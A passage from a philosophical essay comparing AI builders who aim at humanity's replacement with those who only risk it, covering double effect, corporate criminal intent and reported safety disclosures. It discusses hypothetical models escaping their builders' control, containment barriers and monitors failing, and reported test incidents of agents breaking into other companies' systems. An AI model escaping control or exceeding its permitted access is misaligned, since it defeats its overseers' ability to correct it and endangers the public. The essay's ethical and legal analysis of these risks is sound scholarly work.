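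Moschella does see a difference, but thinks the example is a bad test. Readers aren't told what the just cause is, why the grenade has to land there, or why the thrower can't warn the pedestrian first, so they may reasonably condemn both throws. She offers a better pair of cases, in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill a politician whose policies he dislikes. In the first case he wants only to save the five, while in the second he also wants the politician dead. He could honestly tell the politician's widower that politics had nothing to do with her death in the first case, but not in the second.

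The widower would surely care about this, but Scanlon could agree, since this is what he means by the meaning of an act. We can test permission more directly by asking the five people on the track. If the bystander told them that he couldn't help hoping the politician would die, they would hardly agree that he must leave the switch alone. Similarly, the plague's victims would probably still want A to release the model.

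Moschella agrees with Steinhoff about two arsonists like Finkelstein's, one paid to kill the victim and the other only to destroy the house. She thinks they are equally culpable if both regret the death but care more about the money. So even a firm defender of double effect doesn't think intention always makes someone more to blame.

### After the release

A and D are alike only up to the moment of release. If intentions are plans, as Bratman holds, the two builders will then plan for different outcomes. Moschella makes a similar point about the pilots. The tactical bomber will attack when fewer civilians are nearby and use a more accurate bomb if he has one. The terror bomber has no reason to do either, and may choose the busiest hour.

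Suppose that three weeks after release, the model copies itself to computers its builder doesn't control. D will want to shut it down, even if that delays the cure, unless the delay would be worse than the danger. A will welcome what has happened. A has no reason of A's own to add safeguards, act on warnings or repair failures, and has some reason to make things worse.

The 10% risk was an estimate for the model and its safeguards on release day, assuming nobody intervened later. Suppose four in five disasters would give some warning, and a builder who acted on a warning would prevent the disaster three times in four. D's vigilance would then prevent 60% of disasters and lower the risk from 10% to 4%. If A does nothing, A's risk stays at 10%, and A's model causes 480 million more expected deaths than D's, although the two were identical at release.

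This can change what the builders are permitted to do. If the plague would kill only 500 million people, D's release would carry fewer expected deaths than the plague (320 million) and A's would carry more (800 million). D could then have a justification that A lacks, even if intention never makes an act wrong in itself. A's aim matters here because it raises the risk, just as faulty brakes matter to whether someone may drive. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon accepts that intentions can have this "predictive significance". Markoč also allows that a person's character can matter indirectly, as a sign that they may harm people in future.

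But aims are an imperfect guide to conduct. Roughley points out that a pilot who aims only at a munitions depot may not care about the children nearby, or may even delight in killing them. Another pilot may decide to kill children only after agonising over it. The first might be ready to kill children in many more situations than the second. Similarly, suppose an A wanted humanity to dwindle peacefully and was horrified by the thought of a massacre. E, who would not mind replacement, could ignore warnings that this A would act on. D might also ignore a warning because a rival was about to release a model first. And an A who expected inspections could behave exactly like D until the inspections stopped.

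### Deciding before anything has happened

McMahan describes a commander who has to choose a pilot for a justified raid on a military facility beside a children's hospital. One pilot would fly for the right reason but is incompetent and would probably miss. The other is excellent but wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may still send him, because preventing harm matters far more than preventing other people from acting on bad intentions. He would rather save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff than 100 from a murderer who could not kill again.

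A regulator is in a similar position and should start from the risk. If A's project carried a 1% risk, including any risk from how A would behave later, and D's carried 4%, a regulator who could stop only one should stop D's. Stopping A's instead would mean accepting three extra percentage points of risk to everyone's life to keep A from acting on a bad intention.

But the regulator has more reason than the commander to ask about aims. The pilot flies one mission against a target the commander has chosen, while a developer makes hundreds of later decisions, many of which nobody outside the laboratory will see. The more of those decisions the regulator takes away from A, the less A's aim matters to anyone's safety. If A had the only model that could stop the plague, for example, the regulator could allow the release on condition that an independent team ran the model and could shut it down.

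A regulator should treat a builder's stated aim as evidence, but give more weight to an admission than to a denial. A licence applicant who says "I want AI to replace humanity" has little to gain from saying it, so the regulator should take it seriously and ask what the applicant plans to do. Any sensible applicant would say "I dread replacement", whatever their aim. But someone can predict and praise succession, as Sutton does, without pursuing it. If the regulator refused licences merely because of what applicants said, successionists would soon learn to keep quiet. It would do better to ask every builder what would make them stop, and then check whether they stop when it happens.

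A colleague may have better evidence than the regulator because she sees what A does when a test goes badly. She also has her own complaint if A let her join the project believing that A wanted cures, and she could reasonably resign over that even if the release was permissible. But if she would be the one to shut the model down, resigning might leave that decision to A, so she may protect more people by staying.

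## What a company intends and knows

The six builders are individuals, but companies build most advanced AI, because the work takes hundreds of people and huge sums of money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases. Nobody at such a company does everything that A or D does. One team trains a model, another tests it, and executives who have done neither decide whether to release it. So before calling a company reckless or successionist, one needs a way to tell what the company itself intends and knows, as opposed to what the people in it intend and know.

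### Three directors and two questions

Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) why we can't assume that a company believes whatever most of its directors believe. Suppose a company has three directors, Nora, Omar and Petra. They agree that its project is reckless if two conditions hold: the risk of replacement is serious, and nothing the project offers would justify a serious risk.

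| | Is the risk serious? | Would a serious risk be unjustified? | Is the project reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Omar thinks the cures are worth a serious risk. Petra thinks they aren't, but considers this risk tiny. Each director is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

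A cleverer way of counting the votes on each question would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a group will sometimes contradict itself if it lets its members hold any consistent opinions, gives them an equal say, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent, a group has to hold some views that differ from its members' votes on them. For example, the board could vote only on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows. The company would then hold that its project is reckless, although only Nora agrees.

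A company can even hold a view that nobody in it shares when the view depends on three premises. Suppose three directors agree that the project is wrong if the danger is serious, the cures don't justify it, and competition from rivals doesn't justify it either. If each director rejects a different premise and the board votes on each one, every premise passes by two votes to one. The board is then committed to the view that the project is wrong, although all three directors think it is right. List and Pettit conclude that groups can have attitudes of their own and should answer for them, since otherwise people could organise a company so that nobody was to blame for its worst decisions.

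A criminal court would need only the first vote, because the jury decides for itself whether a risk was justified. The board's majority accepts that the risk is serious, so the company is arguably aware of it. Omar's faith in the cures is only an argument to put to the jury. Morally, the other vote matters too. If the board accepts both premises and carries on, the company is acting against its own judgement, like a defendant who thinks nobody should take the risk but takes it for fame.

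Many boards never vote on such questions and instead follow a founder, whose attitude may then effectively be the company's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's founders to keep running the company through a special class of shares. Because Anthropic has several founders, the voting problem could still arise among them.

### Whose mind counts

Courts have mostly avoided these puzzles by choosing particular people and treating their knowledge and intentions as the company's. The results depend heavily on which people they choose. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory's head of safety estimates a 20% chance that a new model will escape and kill someone. She tells the head of research, who approves the release anyway. The chief executive sees a one-page summary that calls the remaining risk acceptable, and the board sees nothing. The model escapes and kills a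 hospital patient.

Under the older English rule, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who is its "directing mind and will" has one. Withers' *Navigating the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) dates the doctrine to 1971, the year of *Tesco v Nattrass*. A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the manager hadn't noticed that the reduced-price packets had run out. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those who direct a company, such as its board and managing director, count as the company itself.

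By that standard, the laboratory probably wasn't reckless, because neither the board nor the chief executive knew of the 20% estimate. The rule favours big companies in which bad news is slow to reach senior management. Even if the chief executive had read the estimate, that knowledge might not have counted as the laboratory's. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that courts have sometimes held that a chief executive's alleged dishonesty didn't count as the company's because the chief executive lacked the necessary authority.

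In 2023, Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within the scope of their authority (*Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*). A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, a substantial part of the company's activities. Osborne Clarke explains that the same rule has covered every kind of offence since 29 June 2026. A good compliance programme is no defence, although it may persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. Prosecutors had not used the 2023 version by July 2026, so courts have yet to decide what counts as a "substantial part".

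The head of research would almost certainly be a senior manager. If he committed a crime by approving the release, the company would be guilty of it too. But the rule applies only when one manager has committed the complete offence, and it doesn't combine two managers' states of mind. If the head of research had approved the release without hearing of the 20% estimate, he might have committed no offence, and the company would then not be guilty through him.

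American law is broader. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the rule that a company is liable for what any employee does within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court upheld this kind of liability in 1909. An American prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the head of research was senior. This makes it easier to convict an AI company, but a conviction is weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because one reckless engineer could make an otherwise careful company guilty.

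Florida's prosecutors requested staff lists and policies from OpenAI. The lists could help them identify individuals with a guilty mind, and the policies could be evidence of what the company itself had decided.

### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques to a teller at once. The bank was legally required to report withdrawals of that size and didn't. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and shouldn't escape liability by doing so. The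 jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, and there was evidence that it had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

This doctrine could matter a great deal in an AI laboratory. Suppose a barrier and a monitor, run by separate teams, stand between a model and the internet. Each team knows that its own safeguard has failed but believes that the other would stop 99% of escape attempts, so each thinks an attempt has a 1% chance of success. Anyone who knew what both teams know would see that an attempt was practically certain to succeed.

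The company probably does not know this. If two strangers each know half the combination to a safe, neither can open it, and it would be odd to say that together they know the combination. Knowledge should be able to guide what someone does, and nobody in the laboratory could have acted on a fact that nobody had worked out. In 2010 another appeals court took a similar view in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refusing to establish a guilty mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by officials who might never have spoken to each other.

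But the two teams work for the same company, which can usually arrange for them to talk. A reasonable test is whether the company had a working way to combine the facts before it made the decision. If it combines reports from twenty teams every week to forecast sales, it can't plausibly claim that it had no way to combine two safety reports. Failing to do so is a serious fault, though closer to negligence than to knowledge. If managers kept the teams apart so that nobody would put the facts together, that would be wilful blindness.

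Estimates also combine differently from facts. If a thousand employees each put the risk of extinction at 10%, the company doesn't know of a risk greater than 10%, because the employees are mostly judging the same evidence. But with a thousand matching estimates, the company would struggle to dismiss the risk as one eccentric's opinion.

Sometimes a company's records contain a fact that no employee knows. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Slabe writes that they came from test environments that staff had failed to seal "due to a misunderstanding". Even under the *Bank of New England* doctrine, which adds together what individual employees know, Anthropic didn't know of the intrusions before the review, because no employee knew of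 them. After the review, it could no longer plead ignorance if it left similar environments open.

### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove that a company had the intention, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires without proving that any one person had it. They can do this by showing that the company's "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture here includes policies, practices and attitudes, in the whole company or the relevant part of it.

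A prosecutor of the imagined laboratory would ask how managers had usually responded to estimates like the head of safety's. If they had overruled the last nine warnings and promoted the people who met their release dates, that would be good evidence of a culture that tolerated recklessness. But the provisions require an underlying offence. Building something that may replace humanity is not in itself a crime, so a culture of accepting that risk would not be enough. Prosecutors have also rarely relied on these provisions, perhaps because a culture is hard to prove to a jury.

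The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems it adopts and keeps, such as its procedures, incentives and automated processes. She calls this systems intentionality. A system can coordinate many people towards a result even if none of them has that result in mind.

It is revealing when a company removes a safeguard, because the company already knows what the safeguard has been preventing. Captain Cook College, in Australia, used agents to recruit students, who paid their fees with government loans. The college used to phone recruits to check that they really wanted to enrol, and it withdrew students who had never logged on before any debt fell on them. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards. Enrolments soared, and many people incurred debts for courses they never took. In 2024 the High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted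 unconscionably.

On Bant's approach, a court would examine the one-page summary that reached the chief executive. If the summary had no space for a probability, and managers had kept it that way after staff complained, the company would have chosen to run a system that hid large risks from the people who decided on releases. Under the directing-mind rule, the same summary would help the company, because it kept the chief executive from learning of the risks.

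It is hard to distinguish a system's purpose from its side effects. A hospital's appointment system produces queues, but nobody thinks the hospital wants them. The test of failure helps if we look at what a company tries to fix. A successionist company would see an obedient model as faulty, while a company like D would see a disobedient one that way.

Anthropic's published plans look more like D's than A's by this test, though they also carry some risk of replacement. Mowshowitz interprets the company's share-offering prospectus to mean that its central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. So Anthropic intends to hand a lot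 of work to AI. This is still delegation as long as people can take the work back. Anthropic lists models "operating outside of our intended controls" among the risks, so it would count losing control as a failure. But it also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and people who can't tell when to take the work back may not do so in time.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts also look for evidence in the AI system itself, using the goals it pursues as a proxy for human intent and its safety features as a proxy for care. The safety features are useful evidence, since people chose them. The goals are much less reliable, because a misaligned system by definition pursues something its developers did not want. If D's model tried to take over the world, that would show that D had failed to align it, not that D was a successionist.

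The law could also punish a company without finding a guilty mind. Slabe proposes an offence modelled on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm, with deployment including internal use. The company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would avoid most of the problems above, but it would treat a company that hoped for replacement the same as one that dreaded it if both had taken the same precautions.

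### Successionists on the staff

Andrew Critch's rough estimate implied that about 15% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean that any AI company is 15% successionist. A brewery staffed entirely by people who never drink is still in business to sell beer. If successionist engineers do the same work as their colleagues, under the same rules, their hopes are not part of what the company intends.

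Conversely, a company can have B's conditional intention when none of its employees does. Suppose a founder writes into the company's rules that it must hand control to any AI that passes a test of worthiness, and then dies. The staff who run the test may privately dread the result but carry out the rule anyway because they need the wages.

Successionists matter more when they control a decision that others can't easily check. One successionist who defines what counts as a failed safety test could change what a company does more than fifty who write code. Suppose she commits a crime by quietly relaxing the test so that a model can break into other companies' computers. Under Britain's new rule, her employer would also be guilty, because, as Osborne Clarke notes, a senior manager's crime counts even if it was against the company's interests. Under the American rule, the company might not be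 guilty if she had done nothing for its benefit. The American result seems morally more accurate, at least about the company's aim, because a company that didn't know of her plan didn't share her purpose, though it is to blame for failing to supervise her.

The case is harder when people with different aims agree on a plan. Suppose the three directors vote unanimously to build a system that no government can switch off. Nora, now a successionist, wants it to take over. Omar wants no regulator to interrupt sales, and Petra wants nothing to stop the search for cures. Their goals differ, but depriving people of control is a step in their shared plan. The company therefore intends at least that form of replacement, even though only Nora wants it for its own sake.

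### Charters and safety promises

A company's charter is its most formal statement of purpose. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance with its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's 2018 charter likewise commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

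These documents are evidence against either company aiming at everyone's death, since directors who pursued that aim would be defying them. They are weaker evidence about risk, because D would sign them too. They are also vague enough that some successionists could accept them, on the grounds that a worthy successor is the best thing humanity could leave behind. A company's actions to carry out its charter are better evidence. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team it created to pursue the goal of benefiting everyone. That looks bad, but how bad depends on who, if anyone, took over the team's work.

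Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies promise to hold back dangerous models, are more specific. They set out what a company intends to do under certain conditions, and outsiders can sometimes see whether the company does it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. Around the same time, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's decision is better evidence of intention because the company gave something up by delaying. Anthropic's conclusion may have been correct, but a company that wanted to avoid a pause would have reached it too.

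Companies also rewrite their promises. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly removing commitments from its safety policy, including one to plan for pauses. The critic infers that Anthropic's real mission is commercial and strategic. It is right to look at what a company does with its promises, but this inference is too quick. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe could drop a promise to pause if it had come to believe that pausing alone would let a more careless rival win. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic takes a similar position in the prospectus, where it treats most measures for slowing AI development as worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. If that is why Anthropic weakened its policy, the change is evidence that the company is willing to take risks, but not that it is indifferent to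 them.

### Warnings to investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. American companies must tell investors what could go wrong before selling shares to the public. Mills reports that Anthropic used about 70,000 words to do this, while Meta used fewer than 16,000. Anthropic words its warning about extinction indirectly. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it as saying that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose existential risks. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger.

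By writing "concerns have been raised", the company admits that it has heard of the danger but not that it believes in it, and that difference matters for culpability. Anthropic's statements about its own systems are much plainer. It told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got round them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. These admissions of particular facts would be more useful to a prosecutor than a general warning about humanity.

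When a prospectus lists a risk, that is strong evidence that the company has thought about it. Most of the directors must also sign the document, so the company knows its contents even under the demanding rule in *Tesco v Nattrass*. The listing is weak evidence that anyone takes the risk seriously, because lawyers tend to list everything out of caution. Investors can sue over a risk that a company hid but hardly ever over one that it exaggerated.

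So the warnings show that the company knows its models' faults and is aware of the larger danger, though it is only partly candid about that danger. A reader told only that unnamed people had raised concerns would not guess that the chief executive's own estimate is as high as 25%.

An investor who reads a company's warning can decide not to buy its shares. The other people at risk can't opt out, so warning them doesn't mean they have consented. But the warning does help them press for laws or prepare for an accident, which is a reason to blame the company less than one that conceals what it knows. Treating every honest warning as the main evidence against the company that gave it would instead penalize honesty, and would discourage disclosure much as the fear of lawsuits does.

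### Staff who think the models are unsafe

In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers publicly described what people at AI companies believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, accused executives of speaking carefully to the press while expressing fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

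If Marks is right, the people at the top are more aware of the danger than the staff as a whole. A large company could then not use the usual defence that the bad news never reached the people in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both reasons fit D. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk.

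Mills (2026) published a more alarming report in November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

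The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean fifty people or most of the staff. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources describe test results as well as feelings, and the companies did not deny the account in their published replies. The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. Both could be true if executives fear a catastrophe in general but don't follow the latest test results. In that case, executives would be aware of the danger but lack the company's best evidence of it, and someone would need to bring it to them. Since publication, no executive at either company can credibly claim not to have heard that staff were worried.

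If many employees think a model is unsafe to release, and their company listens to them and holds it back, the company is doing what a careful builder should. The employees' view alone therefore doesn't show that the company is reckless. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and noted that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence of caution than the statement, but it concerns security, not whether people could control the finished model.

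Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks the danger begins at release, but it also makes the company's internal use harder to defend if something goes wrong. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company had disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work. Nothing suggests that Model 2 was among the systems that frightened employees in November. But if Anthropic were to use one of those systems in the same way, it could not claim to have avoided the risk by never selling the system.

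## Whether the distinction survives when everyone's life is at stake

People who fear that an AI company will kill everyone may not much care whether anyone there wants it to. When eight billion lives are at stake, the difference between A, who aims at replacement (again meaning everyone's death), and D, who dreads it but takes a 10% risk of it, can seem trivial. One might think that the number of deaths far outweighs the difference in intent, that no benefit could justify either project, or that D already deserves as much blame as anyone can.

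### The number of deaths

Suppose A has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is then 8 million for A's project and 800 million for D's. A's project is worse only if each death A aims at counts for more than 100 of the deaths D risks.

It is hard to believe that intention alone has a weight of 100. Anyone who thought so would have to prefer an air raid that killed 99 civilians as a side effect to one that killed a single civilian on purpose, even if both did the same good. Some moral theories use weights that large, but not for intention alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers a rule that people may kill an innocent person only to save a thousand or more, and models it by treating a killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. D would also be killing people, so most of that weight counts equally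 against D.

So D's project is the worse one to allow because its odds of causing deaths are higher, not because the stakes are so large. If A and D each endangered one person instead of eight billion, the expected deaths would be 0.001 and 0.1, and intention would still need a weight above 100 to reverse the order. If the odds were equal, any weight above one would make A's project worse, however many people were alive.

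High stakes would make intention negligible only if intention added a fixed amount to the wrong. Suppose that aiming at death is as bad as causing 1,000 extra deaths, however many people one aims at. If both projects carried a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people, A's would count as 800,001,000 deaths and D's as 800,000,000, which is almost no difference. But A is trying to kill each of those people, and each has a complaint against A that they don't have against D. That is a good reason for the extra weight to grow with the number of victims. A fixed amount might make sense if intention mattered only because it makes A a killer.

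Some philosophers would pay less attention to the odds. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) follows Henry Shue, who argues that we should ignore the exact probability of a massive loss once it passes a minimal level, as long as prevention doesn't cost too much. That reasoning could justify stopping both A and D, but a regulator who could stop only one would be foolish to ignore a hundredfold difference in risk. Shue also requires that people understand well how the loss would come about, and nobody has that understanding of how a superintelligence would behave.

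Expected deaths measure how dangerous A and D are given the real odds, but their culpability depends largely on what they believe and why they act. Suppose A is a poor engineer who is 90% sure of success, though the real chance is 0.1%. A's incompetence protects the public, but A deserves no credit for it. Even if A knows the real odds, only a lack of ability keeps them low, since A would gladly raise them to 100%. D would like the risk to be zero, but could make it zero by stopping, and instead knowingly exposes people to far more danger than A does. There is no agreed way to weigh these faults against each other, but someone could consistently want to stop D first and still blame A more.

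### Whether any benefit is large enough

In Quinn's version of double effect, the proportionality condition requires a greater benefit when the harm is intended. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, suggests a natural way to extend this kind of view to risks. If a harm would count against an act with weight *W* when it is certain, it counts with weight *p* × *W* when its probability is *p*.

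Let *H* be the harm of everyone's death, *p* its probability, and *k* the extra weight on intention, where *k* is greater than one. Two conditions follow:

- D may go ahead only if the expected benefit is greater than *pH*.
- A may go ahead only if the expected benefit is greater than *kpH*.

A's intention therefore changes the verdict only if the benefit lies between *pH* and *kpH*. To see whether the benefits of AI could fall in that range, suppose A and D release identical systems. Each has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of producing the cures, regardless of what its builder hopes for.

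In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses years of life to make a very favourable case for AI. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have an average of about 1,400. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

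If everyone died, the loss would be 40 years of life per person, so a 10% risk is an expected loss of four years each. If an intended loss counts double, A needs an expected benefit of more than eight years.

| Years that success would add to the average life | Expected benefit in years, at 90% | Enough for D (more than 4)? | Enough for A (more than 8)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | No | No |
| 6 | 5.4 | Yes | No |
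| 20 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,360 (Bostrom's assumption) | 1,224 | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, intention makes a difference only if success would add between about 4.4 and 8.9 years to the average life. Curing several major diseases without slowing ageing might add that much, so a builder who promised only cures could be in this range. Bostrom's much larger benefit would justify A's release too, unless intention had a weight of more than 306. Anyone who defends D with figures like his must either accept that a successionist could justifiably release the same system or find another objection to that release.

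Bostrom says that his calculations do not on their own support any particular policy, and they cover only people now alive. When he includes the option of delaying launch while builders make the system safer, he often finds that a pause of months or a few years is better than launching at once.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom hardly considers what people actually want. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result. But Bostrom's averages do leave out fairness. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 people out of 100 if the other three then lived for 1,400 years each, because the total years of life would rise from 4,000 to 4,200. A gamble in which everyone lives or everyone dies is fairer, but life expectancy alone doesn't capture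 the difference.

The harm is far greater if future generations count. In his earlier paper, Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean 10 billion expected deaths, and no increase in the lifespans of people now alive could come close to justifying D's 10% risk. Häggström has come to think that arguments about AI can leave out future generations, because the danger to everyone now living is reason enough to act.

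Counting future generations makes extinction worse, but it also increases the value of any protection AI might give against other dangers. It therefore need not rule out both A and D, which would make intention irrelevant. As before, D could defend a 10% risk on grounds of survival only if the other dangers together had more than a 10% chance of ending humanity. If intention counts double, A would need that chance to be more than about 18%, even if a successful system removed all the other dangers. McKinnon notes that the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. That is just below the level D needs and well below the level A needs. Intention can still make a difference, but the range in which it does now depends on other extinction risks instead of years of life.

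Counting deaths may be the wrong way to measure the harm. McKinnon describes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because of everything humanity could still experience and discover. Most people think the reverse. Samuel Scheffler argues that the living would lose much of their reason to pursue their projects if they knew that nobody would come after them. If either is right, measuring *H* in years of life understates it. That would make D's project harder to justify, but A's would still need *k* times as much benefit.

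### Fairness instead of sums

Moschella would reject these calculations because she thinks that different human goods, and usually the lives of particular people, have no common measure, so adding them up can't settle what to do. In her view, a side effect meets the proportionality condition if accepting it wouldn't break any other moral rule. When the benefits and harms fall on different people, the relevant rule is usually fairness. Her example is bombing a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city. To test whether this is fair, the attackers should ask whether they would still bomb the factory if their own captured soldiers were in a camp next door.

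This test requires D to imagine facing the 10% risk with no say in the project, no shares in the company and no reason to trust the people in charge. If D would object to a stranger in another country taking that risk with D's life on those terms, it is unfair for D to do the same to others. D therefore does not pass the test just because D and D's family are exposed to the same risk as everyone else.

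The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a similar rule for risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on uncertainty. It permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving could meet that condition, since most people put others at a small risk and benefit from being able to travel. AI development is much less reciprocal, because a few builders endanger everyone and hardly anyone else could expose them to a comparable risk.

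On a fairness view, the number of lives at stake matters less than it does in the calculations, because taking a 10% risk with even one unwilling neighbour's life for the sake of cures would be unfair. But the difference between aiming at death and risking it becomes greater. If everyone freely agreed to the gamble, D's project might be fair, but Moschella holds that A's would still be wrong because consent can't make it permissible to aim at destroying a basic good such as life. Readers who accept McMahan's view that consent can cancel the objection to intended harm will find this too strict.

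### A ceiling on blame

Even if intention affects what A may do, it might not affect how much blame A deserves. Knowingly risking everyone's life without a good enough reason may be so bad that nobody could deserve more blame. If D already deserves the most blame possible, A can't deserve more.

Two proposals for new international crimes differ on whether they cover D as well as A. McKinnon wants a crime of "postericide", which covers intentional or reckless conduct that is "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". It could apply to both builders. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, of which only A could be guilty. McKinnon's single crime doesn't imply that A and D are equally to blame, however. She uses Duff's distinction between attacking people and endangering them, and a court could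 take this distinction into account when sentencing.

The ceiling is more plausible for punishment than for blame. A court can't imprison a man for longer than he lives, whether he murdered two people or two hundred. Yet few would say that he deserves no more blame for murdering two hundred than for murdering two. The limit on his punishment comes from how long people live, so it is poor evidence of a limit on what they can deserve.

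A ceiling on blame would also erase many differences besides the one between A and D. If a 10% risk of extinction is enough to reach the ceiling, then raising the risk to 90% would not increase a builder's blame, and cutting it from 20% to 10% would not reduce it. It would be odd to conclude this from the enormous importance of human survival.

A defender could say instead that blame rises ever more slowly and never quite reaches its maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that a builder who causes *N* expected deaths gets a blame score of 100 × *N* ÷ (*N* + 1 million), and that intended deaths count double. At 1,000 expected deaths, the reckless builder scores about 0.1 and the one who intends them about 0.2. At 800 million, they score 99.88 and 99.94. The difference almost disappears, but only because the formula treats intention as a way of adding deaths. If people blame A for trying to kill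 them and D for gambling with their lives, those complaints are different, and they remain different even when both are extremely serious.

In practice, a court is unlikely to reach a maximum punishment at which intention no longer matters. Any builder who survives to be tried will face a charge such as attempted murder, a felony under the *Model Penal Code*, or reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour, so intention can still greatly affect the punishment.

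### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

The absolute ban on aiming at an innocent person's death clearly separates A from D without our having to decide how much weight intention has. But it gives very strange results when the chance of death is tiny. Suppose A releases a system that will cure a plague, hoping for a one-in-a-trillion accident that would kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is 0.008, yet the ban applies to A just as it would if everyone's death were certain.

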